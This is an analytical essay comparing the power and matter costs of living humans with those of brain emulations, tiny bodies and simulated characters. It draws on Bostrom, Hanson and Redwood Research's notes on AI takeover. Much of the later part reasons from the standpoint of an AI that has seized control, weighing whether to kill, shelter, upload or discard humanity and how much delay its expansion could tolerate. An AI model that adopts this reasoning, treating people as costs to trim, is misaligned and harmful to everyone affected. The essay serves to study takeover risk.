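Nobody has put a person into torpor like a bear's. The nearest medical treatment is to sedate and cool patients after a cardiac arrest, often to about 33°C for a day or so. Metabolism falls by roughly 7 percent per degree, so cooling someone by four degrees cuts their resting energy use by about a quarter.

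Torpor, like slowing down a simulated character, would not help an AI that valued how much life people experience. A person who spent 11 months of each year in torpor at 20 watts and one month awake at 100 watts would average about 27 watts. It would take 12 such people to have as much waking life as one person who never entered torpor, and together they would use 320 watts instead of 100.

### A brain without a body

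The brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, so an AI might keep the brain and replace the rest of the body with machines. A pump would have to deliver blood, or a substitute, carrying oxygen and sugar. The brain receives about 0.75 litres of blood a minute at a pressure of roughly 13,000 pascals, so pumping it would take less than 0.2 watts before losses in the pump.

Experiments have sustained isolated animal brains only for hours. Robert White's group in Cleveland did this with monkey brains in the 1960s. In 2019 a team at Yale restored circulation and some cell activity in pig brains four hours after the pigs died, and maintained both for six hours. The brains showed none of the coordinated electrical activity associated with awareness, and the fluid pumped through them contained drugs that suppress it. These experiments show that machines can support a brain for a short time,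 but they give little reason to think a conscious person could live this way for decades.

The saving might also be smaller than the brain's 20 watts suggests. If making sugar with electricity took as much energy as making the bacterial food described earlier, one brain would need 130 to 250 watts of electricity, compared with 670 to 1,300 for a whole person. But a brain with no senses would hardly be a flourishing human, so the AI would probably have to simulate a body and surroundings for it. On 2026 hardware, this simulation could use enough power to cancel most of the saving. More efficient computers would largely remove this problem.

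### Keeping fewer people

Halving everyone's height would save about four-fifths of humanity's food energy. Reducing the population to one-fifth would save the same amount without any new biology. An AI that wanted humans to exist but did not care how many could cut the population much further, down to the smallest that could last.

Conservation biologists have estimated this limit for animals. In 1980 Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to evolve. Effective size counts only the breeders in an idealised population, so the real number of animals usually has to be several times higher. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues argued for doubling both figures. Lochran Traill and colleagues combined studies of 212 species in 2007 and found a median minimum viable population of 4,169.

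Estimates of the smallest viable human population come mostly from research on starships that would travel for many generations. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people to allow for disasters and preserve genetic diversity. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules prevented relatives from having children together. Both estimates are based on ordinary inheritance, and an AI that stored frozen embryos or repaired harmful mutations could probably manage with fewer people.

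At 2 kilowatts each, enough for a comfortable life in a sealed habitat, 40,000 people would need 80 megawatts. That is about a 200,000th of what all 8.2 billion would need, a far larger reduction than shrinking people could achieve. Keeping fewer people does not reduce the resources each one needs, so the gap per person between a living human and a simulated or miniature one stays the same. It also saves little if the AI keeps the whole biosphere for them. An AI could reach such a number without killing anyone if births stayed low for long enough, but that would not protect people now alive from an AI that wanted the resources quickly.

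### Tiny bodies for fast emulations

Sandberg did not think that smaller people would do much for the climate. New Nostradamus of the North (2012), a blog critical of the proposal, quotes him as calling the proposal's methods "too weak, indirect and slow". He preferred to aim for a civilisation that had moved beyond biology. Its minds might still have bodies, which could be far smaller than any that has to contain a living brain.

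*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the fullest account, describing an economy run by emulations, or "ems". Most ems would live in virtual reality, but some would do physical work through robot bodies, and the faster an em thought, the smaller its body would be. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) explains why. A person's fastest reactions take about a tenth of a second, and human limbs can move back and forth at most about ten times a second, so mind and body are well matched. If the mind ran 16 times faster, a full-sized arm would seem to move 16 times slower.

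Shortening an arm without changing its shape or materials lets it move back and forth proportionally faster. An em that thinks 16 times as fast as a person would therefore feel comfortable in a body a sixteenth as tall, or about 11 centimetres. An em that thinks 1,000 times as fast would have a body a millimetre or two tall. Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker to it and wind stronger.

Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, had earlier estimated how small a body could be if it carried its own computer. He scaled down a six-foot person and filled half the brain space with memory and half with processors, using Eric Drexler's figures for hypothetical mechanical computers built atom by atom. If an upload needs 10^15 bits of memory, the body is 6.8 millimetres tall and moves 266 times as fast as a person's. If the upload also needs 10^15 instructions per second to run at human speed,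 the processors can run it at 640 times human speed.

Those processors would give off 56 watts. In Hanson's formula, heat is proportional to the square of processor speed. Slowing the processors until the mind only just kept up with the body would reduce the heat to about 10 watts, which is still a lot for something the size of an ant.

The design also depends on computers that nobody can build. Drexler's processors would perform about 10^16 instructions per joule, some 10,000 times as many operations as 2026 hardware. With today's chips, a mind running 640 times as fast as a person's would need about 640 kilowatts. It would have to control its body by radio from a separate building, close enough that signal delay did not slow its reactions.

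An em in virtual reality needs no body, so giving it a tiny one would not make it cheaper to keep. An AI would have reason to build tiny bodies if it counted only people who lived in the physical world but did not require them to be flesh. The tiny bodies would then mostly save space. Hanson imagined small cities with real but miniature plants and wooden houses, and thought that billions of ems might live in a single office building.

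## How large the cost gap is

The ratio of a living person's power use to a substitute's ranges from 10^-11 to 6 × 10^13. The smallest ratio comes from comparing a human body with a metabolome-level emulation on 2026 hardware. The largest comes from comparing one person's share of the Earth's sunlight with a simulated character on a computer at the Landauer limit. A cost gap therefore means little without the accounting boundary, the substitute and the computer used to calculate it.

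In the table, a value above 1 means the substitute needs less power than the person. The upper half assumes 10^12 operations per joule, and the lower half assumes 3.5 × 10^17, the Landauer limit with 1,000 erased bits per operation. The character in the lower half is a language model with 32 billion weights that talks for 16 hours a day.

| Computer | Upkeep counted for the living person | Simulated character | Emulation, 10^15 FLOP/s | Emulation, 10^18 FLOP/s | Emulation, 10^22 FLOP/s | Emulation, 10^25 FLOP/s |
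|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 hardware | (power of the substitute) | 2 W | 1 kW | 1 MW | 10 GW | 10 TW |
| | Body, 100 W | 50 | 0.1 | 10^-4 | 10^-8 | 10^-11 |
| | Food made with electricity, 1 kW | 500 | 1 | 0.001 | 10^-7 | 10^-10 |
| | Comfortable life in a sealed habitat, 2 kW | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 2 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| | Sunlight on one wheat field, 113 kW | 56,000 | 110 | 0.1 | 10^-5 | 10^-8 |
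| | Share of the Earth's sunlight, 21 MW | 10^7 | 21,000 | 21 | 0.002 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Landauer limit | (power of the substitute) | 0.4 µW | 3 mW | 3 W | 30 kW | 30 MW |
| | Body, 100 W | 3 × 10^8 | 35,000 | 35 | 0.004 | 4 × 10^-6 |
| | Food made with electricity, 1 kW | 3 × 10^9 | 350,000 | 350 | 0.04 | 4 × 10^-5 |
| | Comfortable life in a sealed habitat, 2 kW | 5 × 10^9 | 700,000 | 700 | 0.07 | 7 × 10^-5 |
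| | Sunlight on one wheat field, 113 kW | 3 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^7 | 40,000 | 4 | 0.004 |
| | Share of the Earth's sunlight, 21 MW | 6 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^6 | 730 | 0.7 |

The table has no column for miniature people because better computers would not change their result. Someone of half the usual height with a 600-gram brain needs about 26 watts of food energy, so a full-sized person needs about 4 times as much. The ratio is still about 4 if we count the energy used to produce the food, but it falls to 1 if the small person needs the whole biosphere, just as a full-sized person does.

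### Where the answer changes sign

On 2026 hardware, an emulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s draws 1 megawatt. That is 10,000 times the power a human body uses, but only about a twentieth of one person's equal share of the sunlight reaching Earth.

The second comparison is biased in the emulation's favor because it counts the electricity the computer uses, not the sunlight needed to generate it. With solar cells that convert 20 percent of the light, 1 megawatt of electricity takes 5 megawatts of sunlight, and the ratio drops from 21 to about 4. The median solar farm converts only 4.9 percent of the sunlight that falls on its whole site. At that rate the emulation needs 20 megawatts of sunlight, and the ratio is almost exactly 1.

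An emulation running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws 1 kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body, but that comparison leaves out the power needed to produce food. Making a full diet from electricity takes about 1 kilowatt, the same as the emulation. Heating, clean water and the other requirements of a comfortable life bring the living person's total to twice the emulation's. A factor of two is well within the error of these estimates. Fetching data from ordinary memory could also add 3 to 320 kilowatts to the emulation's power, in which case the living person would need less.

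The simulated character needs less power than the living person in every row. At 2 watts it needs a fiftieth of what a body needs, and even with long hidden reasoning, at about 7 watts, it needs a fourteenth. If the AI gave each character a private view drawn by ordinary game graphics, at a few hundred watts, the character would need more power than a body but still less than a person in a sealed habitat.

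More efficient computers would reverse some of these results. At the Landauer limit, the 10^18 FLOP/s emulation needs 3 watts, and a body needs about 35 times as much. An emulation at 10^22 FLOP/s still needs about 290 times as much power as a body, but that result depends on the assumption of 1,000 bit erasures per operation. If each operation could erase only one bit, the same emulation would need 29 watts, which is less than a body needs.

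The break-even point for any pair is easy to calculate:

break-even FLOP/s = person's watts × operations per joule

The break-even rate for a body is 10^14 FLOP/s on 2026 hardware and 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at the Landauer limit. For a person in a sealed habitat, the rates are 2 × 10^15 and 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Conventional chips at their estimated limit of 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule would break even with the habitat at about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is slightly less than a spiking network needs if the program updates every synapse at every step.

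Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to eventually cost much less than a human brain and body. They imagine a 120-fold difference in energy use, which would require each mind to run on 17 watts if a person uses 2 kilowatts. With 17 watts, conventional chips at their limit could perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, enough for Carlsmith's central estimate but not for most emulations.

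Moving living people from the open planet into sealed habitats would cut the power each person needs from 21 megawatts to 2 kilowatts, a factor of about 10,000, without replacing anyone. An AI looking for the lowest-power way to satisfy its preference would therefore compare an emulation with a person in a habitat, unless its preference ruled habitats out. The rows for the Earth's sunlight are the right comparison only for an AI that requires forests and weather for living people but accepts emulations that have neither.

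### Counting matter

An AI might also want the atoms in people's homes, food and equipment. People do not use up matter the way they use up energy, since a sealed habitat can recycle the same water and carbon indefinitely. But the AI cannot use that matter for anything else while people are using it.

With today's machines, an emulation needs a greater mass of equipment than a living person does. A rack of 72 AI chips weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, or about 20 kilograms per chip. About 250 Rubin chips, which would weigh 5 tonnes, can perform 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. But storing the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a spiking network takes about 28,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, or some 550 tonnes. By NASA's figures, the chambers that grow one person's food weigh about 6.6 tonnes. A Mars base with its own reactor and cooling would bring the total to around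 50 tonnes.

Simulated characters need far less. If one chip holds 512 conversations at once, each character accounts for about 40 grams of hardware.

### One human-second as 10^39 operations

A much larger figure for the value of a person's matter comes from a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, writing under Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover. The commenter assumed that a minimally comfortable person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that mass in total, and that an advanced computer could perform at least 10^35 operations per second per kilogram:

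80 kilograms × 100 × 10^35 = 8 × 10^38 operations per second

The matter used to keep one person alive could instead perform 10^39 operations per second, rounded up. The commenter equated one second of this with about 3 billion years of work by every computer in existence, and thought it ruled out an AI keeping people who had not been uploaded. At 10^18 FLOP/s per emulation, the same 8 tonnes could run 8 × 10^20 emulations, so the gap is close to 10^21. Those who replied did not dispute the arithmetic, but argued about whether anyone with power would act on such a number.

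The 8 tonnes are reasonable, and close to NASA's figure for the growing chambers. The 10^35 operations are harder to defend, although speed alone is no obstacle. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derives the fastest possible rate from quantum mechanics:

maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ

E is the energy available to the computer's logic gates, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but it would be a billion-degree plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter, he imagines storing one bit on each of a kilogram's 10^25 atomic nuclei and operating on each bit 10^15 times a second, which gives 10^40 operations per second. The commenter's figure is a hundred-thousandth of that and, by Lloyd's formula, requires only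 about 17 joules in the gates at any moment.

The trouble is that a kilogram of this computer gives off 2.9 × 10^14 watts of heat if each operation erases one bit at room temperature. Eight tonnes would need 2.3 × 10^18 watts, about 13 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun's entire output could power only 1.3 × 10^12 kilograms of it, the mass of a rocky asteroid about a kilometre across.

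An AI in that position would run out of energy long before it ran out of rock, so leaving a person 8 tonnes would barely limit what it could do. Leaving the person 2 kilowatts of power would limit it more. At the Landauer limit, with 1,000 erasures per operation, that power could support 7 × 10^20 operations per second, enough for 700 emulations at 10^18 FLOP/s each, which reduces the gap from 10^21 to 700.

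Reversible computing is the best reply to this, and Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible. Matter might then become the scarcer resource. But Lloyd expects every real computer to give off some heat, because it has to correct errors and erase the information they leave behind.

Emulations probably have to erase some information too. Even at Sandberg's very weak bound of 10^11 bits per second for a whole brain, 8 × 10^20 emulations would produce 230 gigawatts of heat from 8 tonnes of matter. If the computer were a ball as dense as water, it would be 2.5 metres across, and its surface would have to be at about 21,000 kelvin, more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun, to radiate the heat away.

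Operations per kilogram also depend on a computer's size and shape. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) analyses how fast a region of space can keep computing when power must enter and heat must leave through its surface. Doubling a ball's width gives it eight times the matter but only four times the surface, so a computer that erases bits can do half as much per kilogram. At room temperature, the 8-tonne ball could radiate about 9 kilowatts, enough for some 3,100 emulations at the table's Landauer efficiency. Spreading the same matter into thin sheets would allow more emulations, if the AI had the energy to run them.

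Memory also limits the number of emulations. A spiking network needs 8 petabytes, or 6.4 × 10^16 bits, so 8 tonnes of matter could store only 1.3 trillion emulations, even with one bit on every nucleus. To use all the computing speed the commenter assumed, each emulation would have to run about 600 million times faster than a person. That might suit an AI that counted years of experience, but an AI that counted people would be limited to 1.3 trillion, unless many were identical copies or the emulations could share memory.

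The commenter called the calculation a napkin estimate, but it is right about which needs less power: a computer near the Landauer limit could run at 10^18 FLOP/s on much less than a living person uses. The extra 18 orders of magnitude come from assuming that an AI could power and cool as much computing matter as it liked.

The Earth has about 7 × 10^14 kilograms of matter per living person. At 10^35 operations per kilogram, counting all of it as people's upkeep would inflate the gap further, to nearly 10^32. But most of that matter is deep underground and supplies little except gravity, which a rotating habitat could imitate.

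### How many people the cosmos could hold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published several pairs of estimates of how many biological and emulated people could live in the future. The ratio between the two numbers differs by many orders of magnitude from pair to pair, so it is not a reliable measure of the cost gap.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom supposed that a star could support 10^10 biological people or power a computer performing 10^42 operations per second. At 10^17 operations per second for each mind, the computer could run 10^25 people, which is 10^15 times as many. Most of this gap comes from starlight that the biological people don't use. A star like the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which works out to 38 watts for each emulation and 3.8 × 10^16 watts for each biological person, more than a fifth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If biological people instead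 lived in sealed habitats that used 2 kilowatts per person, the same star could support 1.9 × 10^23 of them, and the ratio would be about 50.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives an even larger ratio. It assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet that people could live on, each with a billion inhabitants for a billion years. Across all the stars humanity could reach, this gives about 10^35 human lives of a century each. For emulations, it assumes that solar collectors around each star power computers running close to the Landauer limit. At 10^18 operations per second, a century-long emulated life takes about 10^27 operations, and the reachable stars could power enough computing for 10^58 such lives, which is 10^23 times the number of biological lives.

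Around an average star, this compares 10^8 living people with 10^29 emulations. The emulations also continue for about 30 billion years, while the living population lasts only one billion. Bostrom notes that the biological figure is probably far too low, because people could build rotating habitats instead of settling planets. These could allow perhaps 10^43 lives, which brings the ratio down to 10^15. If living people used all the starlight, at 2 kilowatts each, the ratio at any one time would fall to about 500,000. That is still about 750 times larger than the corresponding entry in the table above, because Bostrom's computers perform about 2.6 × 10^20 operations per joule, which is enough energy to erase little more than one bit per operation.

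*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives a third pair of figures, with lower bounds of 10^34 biological life-years and 10^54 emulated ones, a ratio of 10^20. It equates the emulated years with 10^71 operations, which allows only 10^17 operations per emulated year. In 2003, Bostrom had allowed 10^17 per second. At that rate, 10^71 operations would run about 3 × 10^46 emulated years, and the ratio would fall to 3 × 10^12.

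Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, warns that Bostrom never meant his figures as a simple scaling law, and objects that a billion people per star system is fewer than almost every estimate of what the Earth alone can support. Newberry's calculation for digital people sets aside 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight and gives each mind 20 watts, the power of a human brain. A footnote divides by 12 watts instead, which gives 140 trillion minds rather than 85 trillion, but both round to 10^14. That is about 10^4 times the 11 billion living people Newberry assumes for Earth.

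For the Solar System, Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion, roughly the Sun's output divided by the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This keeps the ratio near 10^4. For the Milky Way, the ratio jumps to 10^9, which looks like an arithmetical error. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people by 10^11 stars gives 2 × 10^30, but the report has 10^25. The apparent error carries over to the estimate for the whole reachable universe. Newberry's worked example also uses 10^9 as the efficiency of digital lives.

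| Estimate | Biological | Digital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste*, people alive at one time in the local supercluster | 10^23 | 10^38 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom (2013), life-years | 10^34 | 10^54 | 10^20 |
| *Superintelligence*, lives on habitable planets | 10^35 | 10^58 | 10^23 |
| *Superintelligence*, lives in built habitats | 10^43 | 10^58 | 10^15 |
| Newberry, lives per century on Earth | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^4 |
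| Newberry, Solar System | 10^19 | 10^23 | 10^4 |
| Newberry, Milky Way as published | 10^25 | 10^34 | 10^9 |
| Newberry, Milky Way from the stated inputs | 2 × 10^30 | 10^34 | 5 × 10^3 |

Newberry's ratio is the most useful of these, but it mainly reflects which energy is counted for each kind of person. Newberry counts about 15 megawatts of sunlight for each living person, much as in the Earth rows of the main table, but 12 or 20 watts for each digital person. Digital people would outnumber living ones by another factor of 100 if they could use all the sunlight. The 20-watt figure is a hope about future hardware, since 20 watts can run only 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 2026 chips, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

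Greenblatt's guesses imply that preserving the Earth would cost about 1,000 times as much as keeping only uploads, but they mostly reflect the cost of delaying the AI's expansion rather than the cost of upkeep.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how far each can move the ratio while the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
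| Whether matter or energy is the scarce resource | Gap of 8 × 10^20 or 700 for a 10^18 emulation | 18 |
| How much starlight living people can use | One inhabited planet per ten stars, or habitats using all the light | 15 |
| Level of detail | 10^15 to 10^25 FLOP/s | 10 |
| Efficiency of the computer | 2026 hardware to the Landauer limit | 5.5 |
| Accounting boundary | Body to share of the Earth's sunlight | 5.3 |
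| Bits erased per operation at the Landauer limit | 1,000 to 1 | 3 |
| Whether a simulated character counts as human | 1 kilowatt to 2 watts on 2026 hardware | 2.7 |
| Energy for fetching data from memory | Negligible, or up to 320 kilowatts at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Converting sunlight to electricity | 100 to 4.9 percent | 1.3 |
| Size of the living body | 100 to 26 watts | 0.6 |

The two largest entries are the easiest to settle because they mostly disappear once computers and living people draw on the same energy supply. Each comes either from letting the computers use a resource that living people are not given in the calculation, or from ignoring the energy the computers need. A quoted gap of 10^15 or more for an emulation probably comes from one of these two choices.

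The level of detail in a simulation matters more than any likely improvement in hardware. Simulating the metabolome takes 10^25 FLOP/s, seven orders of magnitude more than the 10^18 needed for a spiking network. That increase is larger than the entire efficiency gain possible between 2026 chips and the Landauer limit. Neuroscience could narrow this range by showing which details affect behaviour, but an AI might care about details that don't.

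The level of detail and the accounting boundary both depend on what the AI requires, so some combinations in the main table are less likely than others. The largest ratios, for example, apply only to an AI that accepts a talking program as a human but insists on an entire biosphere for a living person. An AI that was lenient about both would compare a character with a person in a sealed habitat, and would find that the person costs 1,000 times as much as the character does on 2026 hardware. If the AI instead required ion channels in its emulations and an intact Earth for its living people, a person would cost only 0.002 times as much as an emulation, and the AI would keep the living people until its computers became at least 500 times more efficient.

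## When a cheaper substitute would change the outcome

A substitute that costs a thousandth as much would save $999 on a $1,000 expense, but less than a cent on a one-cent expense. Most people would change their plans for the first saving, and hardly anyone would for the second. An AI could likewise ignore a very large cost ratio if both options took a negligible share of its resources.

Keeping all 8.2 billion people in sealed habitats would take about 16 terawatts. An AI that collected the Sun's whole output would use 4 × 10^-14 of it to do this. Replacing everyone with 1-kilowatt emulations would save half of that power, and replacing them with simulated characters would save nearly all of it.

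The same 16 terawatts would be most of the power available to an AI that had only just taken over, because humanity's entire supply is 20 terawatts. But that AI would have only today's computers, on which an emulation needs half a person's power at best and often far more. At that stage, only replacing people with simulated characters would free much power. By the time better computers made emulations need much less power, the AI would probably have so much energy that the saving would hardly matter.

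### Delay as the main cost

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research are about an AI that can eventually spread to other galaxies. He thinks upkeep is negligible for such an AI, and that the main drawback of keeping people alive is delay. The AI would start by building industry on Earth as fast as it could, which might boil the oceans. To keep people alive, it would have to build more slowly, and the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies permanently out of reach in the meantime.

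A rough calculation gives the size of the loss. Ships that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, and a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast, in proportion, as its radius:

share of galaxies lost ≈ 3 × years of delay ÷ 16.5 billion

If the AI delays by one year, it therefore loses about 1.8 × 10^-10 of everything in reach. Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies range from about 4 billion to 20 billion, so it would lose between one and four galaxies.

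Greenblatt guesses that moving people into shelters would delay the AI by less than a year, and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth habitable and building in space instead would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one. By the formula, a three-year delay uses up 5.5 × 10^-10 of the AI's eventual resources, which fits his estimate that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of them.

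Upkeep matters far less to the AI than delay. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a whole star permanently would take far less than 10^-20 of all galactic resources. With 100 billion stars in a galaxy, that star is worth less to the AI than avoiding a delay of a thousandth of a second.

This is why he thinks keeping people physically alive costs only zero to three orders of magnitude more than uploading them. The AI would have to round people up and then either shelter or scan them, and its expansion would have to wait in either case. Avoiding killing people during the takeover and giving up any other use it had for them would cost the same under both options.

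His guess that keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth of resources is harder to defend, because a trillionth corresponds to a delay of two days and scanning eight billion brains would take far longer. In the comments under the notes, he described the delays for sheltering and scanning as comparable, which is more plausible.

The table uses the formula to convert between delays and shares.

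| What the AI does for people | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them one star permanently | equivalent to under 0.001 seconds | under 10^-20 |
| Keeps them only as uploads | 2 days (from the guess of a trillionth) | 10^-12 |
| Moves them into shelters | probably under 1 month | under 1.5 × 10^-11 |
| Leaves the Earth habitable | probably under 1 year, at most 3 | under 1.8 × 10^-10, at most 5.5 × 10^-10 |

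Greenblatt lists several cases in which a slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year of delay, it would lose 0.8 percent of everything it wanted by waiting a month, about 500 million times the figure in the table. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that stopped to help people would lose much of its share. Or the AI might never get round to such a tiny priority, as often happens with people and organisations. He put the chance that a slight motive exists at about 85 percent and the chance that one of these problems defeats it at about 20 percent, which leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough.

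The cost gap doesn't affect some of the other dangers he describes. He expected about half of the people now alive to die if an AI took over, with industrial expansion causing about 30 percentage points of that. He expected most of the rest to die during the takeover, because killing them would help the AI win. After the discussion he became somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that expansion would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, at about 35 percent.

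### What the commenters objected to

One commenter under Redwood Research's notes pointed out that an AI could pause its uploaded humans and store them in case it ever met aliens who valued humans. Another thought stored copies would appeal to more buyers than living people would, since the AI could later run them or even rebuild the Solar System around them.

Greenblatt agreed that an upload that never runs again is dead. But he thought running some uploads would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that even a slight motive would be enough. However few resources it took, an AI that kept the copies only to sell would have no motive to run them before a buyer appeared.

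Another commenter objected that a billionth of the cosmos could still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their money on apples. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them nothing if it had a better use for the galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which you'd give up a billionth of your resources even after learning you were extremely rich. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepted that humans often behave this way but thought it poorly described AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The human example shows that a mind can have this kind of preference, but it is weak evidence about how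 often training would produce one.

The same commenter worried about plans with many steps. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random and picks the Earth over a rival use one time in a hundred. If saving the Earth took three separate decisions with those odds, its chance would fall to one in a million.

Greenblatt and one commenter also disagreed about where the AI would get its building material. It could begin its solar collectors with matter from the Earth, or spare the Earth and start with the Moon and then Mercury, which the commenter thought might be much slower. Greenblatt answered that the AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, pause briefly while it moved people into them, and then carry on using the Earth. The commenter accepted that the delay was proportionally small but still considered the resulting loss large, at between two and eleven galaxies for a three-year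 delay.

Shelters become less practical if the AI also cares about whales and chimpanzees. It would then have to move whole ecosystems, and leaving the Earth alone might be easier. Greenblatt accepted the point, although he thought an AI would more naturally care about what humans want than about other animals.

### The same costs under three preferences

The peach argument shows that the amount of resources an option requires has no fixed effect on what an AI does. Suppose an AI has 10^12 units of resources and counts both living people and uploads as flourishing humans. Keeping everyone alive on an intact Earth takes 1,000 units, a billionth of the total. Keeping them as uploads takes 1 unit, which is a trillionth of the total and 1,000 times less.

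In the first case, the AI wants as many flourishing humans as its resources can support. With 1,000 units of resources, it can have eight billion living people or eight trillion uploads, so it chooses uploads. It would make the same choice if uploads needed only 1 percent fewer resources than living people. Only the ratio between the two requirements matters, so a larger budget would not help living people, because the AI would use it for more uploads.

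Now suppose the AI sets aside a fixed budget for humanity, gains nothing by underspending it, and would somewhat rather have living people than uploads. With 2,000 units it keeps the living people. With 100 units it can run only the uploads, and with half a unit it can do neither. The difference in cost matters only if the budget is between 1 unit, which is enough for the uploads, and 1,000 units, which is enough for the living people.

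Shelters greatly narrow that range. A one-month delay loses about 15 units, so any budget above 15 would keep people physically alive. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough about human survival to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on it, not counting anything others might offer in return. A ten-billionth is 100 units here, which would easily be enough for the shelters but might not be enough for the Earth.

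The last AI has no budget for humanity and puts each block of resources to its best use. Suppose a unit of resources used for its main projects is worth 1 point. If it values humanity's existence at 500 points in either form, uploads give it a net gain of 499 points, while living people give it a net loss of 500. If it values uploads at 4,500 points and living people at 5,000, it still chooses uploads, for a net gain of 4,499 instead of 4,000. Living people survive only if they are worth at least 999 points more to it than uploads.

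This AI responds to the difference between the two costs rather than their ratio. If living people cost 1 unit and uploads a thousandth of a unit, living people would still cost 1,000 times as much, but they would need to be worth only about 1 point more than uploads for the AI to keep them.

Greenblatt and the commenter who brought up peaches disagree about which kind of AI to expect. If an AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people learned that it could reach a thousand times as many galaxies, it would have a thousand times as much to use on people. An AI that weighed each block of resources separately would see no reason to use more on them, because each galaxy would be worth as much to it as before.

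Even a budget set as a share of wealth could be too small if the AI had many other weak preferences. One commenter thought the AI might care about a nearly endless list of other things as much as it cared about humans. With ten billion equally strong preferences, it could give each at most a ten-billionth of its resources.

| How the AI decides | Choice when living people cost 1,000 and uploads cost 1 | What decides it |
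|---|---|---|
| As many humans as possible per unit | Uploads, whatever the budget | The ratio, if it is above 1 |
| Fixed budget, with some preference for living people | Living people if the budget is at least 1,000 | The size of the budget |
| Each block goes to its best use | Living people only if worth at least 999 points more than uploads and at least 1,000 in total | The difference between the two costs |

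### The one-time cost of a scan

Making an upload also requires scanning the brain first, a cost that living people don't have. Scanning destroys the brain and involves fixing the tissue chemically, cutting or expanding it, photographing it in enough detail to show every synapse, and tracing each neuron through the images.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original study of the worm *C. elegans* and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. They expect the cost to fall to about $1 by 2030. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that checking the tracing of a single rodent neuron costs about $1,000. The cost of mapping one person's brain is the cost per neuron multiplied by 86 billion, the number of neurons in the brain.

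| Cost per neuron | Basis | Cost for one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | Original worm map | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Checking one rodent neuron | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent work on small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a $1 billion human map | $0.9 billion |

Estimates that start from the equipment fall near the bottom of this table. Schons expects the first human brain to cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, if software takes over nearly all the checking. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that a human map could cost less than $1 billion within ten years. That estimate depends on giving each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match up the pieces of a cell without human help.

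Imaging is slow even if tracing costs nothing. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that, with one method, $100 million of microscopes would take almost four years to image a mouse brain and about 9,000 years to image a human one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that a better design could image a human brain in a year with 16,000 microscopes, for around $4 billion. That design would combine tissue expansion with faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution.

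If each of those microscopes used 1 kilowatt, including its computers, one scan would take as much energy as keeping a living person in a sealed habitat for 8,000 years. An upload that needed almost no power would have to replace the living person for that long to save as much energy as the scan used, and a 1-kilowatt upload would have to do so for 16,000 years. An AI planning for billions of years could easily accept that delay.

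Scanning all 8.2 billion people in one year would be much harder. It would take 130 trillion microscopes and 1.3 × 10^17 watts, about three-quarters of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI might find a more efficient method, but according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, even a superintelligence probably couldn't avoid the slow physical work of extracting so much detail from a brain.

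The AI would also have to learn which details to record. By the same analysis, an AI able to do all the research would still need at least six months, and probably more than a year, to produce the first human emulation. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and the AI would need to test its method on mice. If it scanned people before it was ready and missed an important molecule, it could not record that molecule later.

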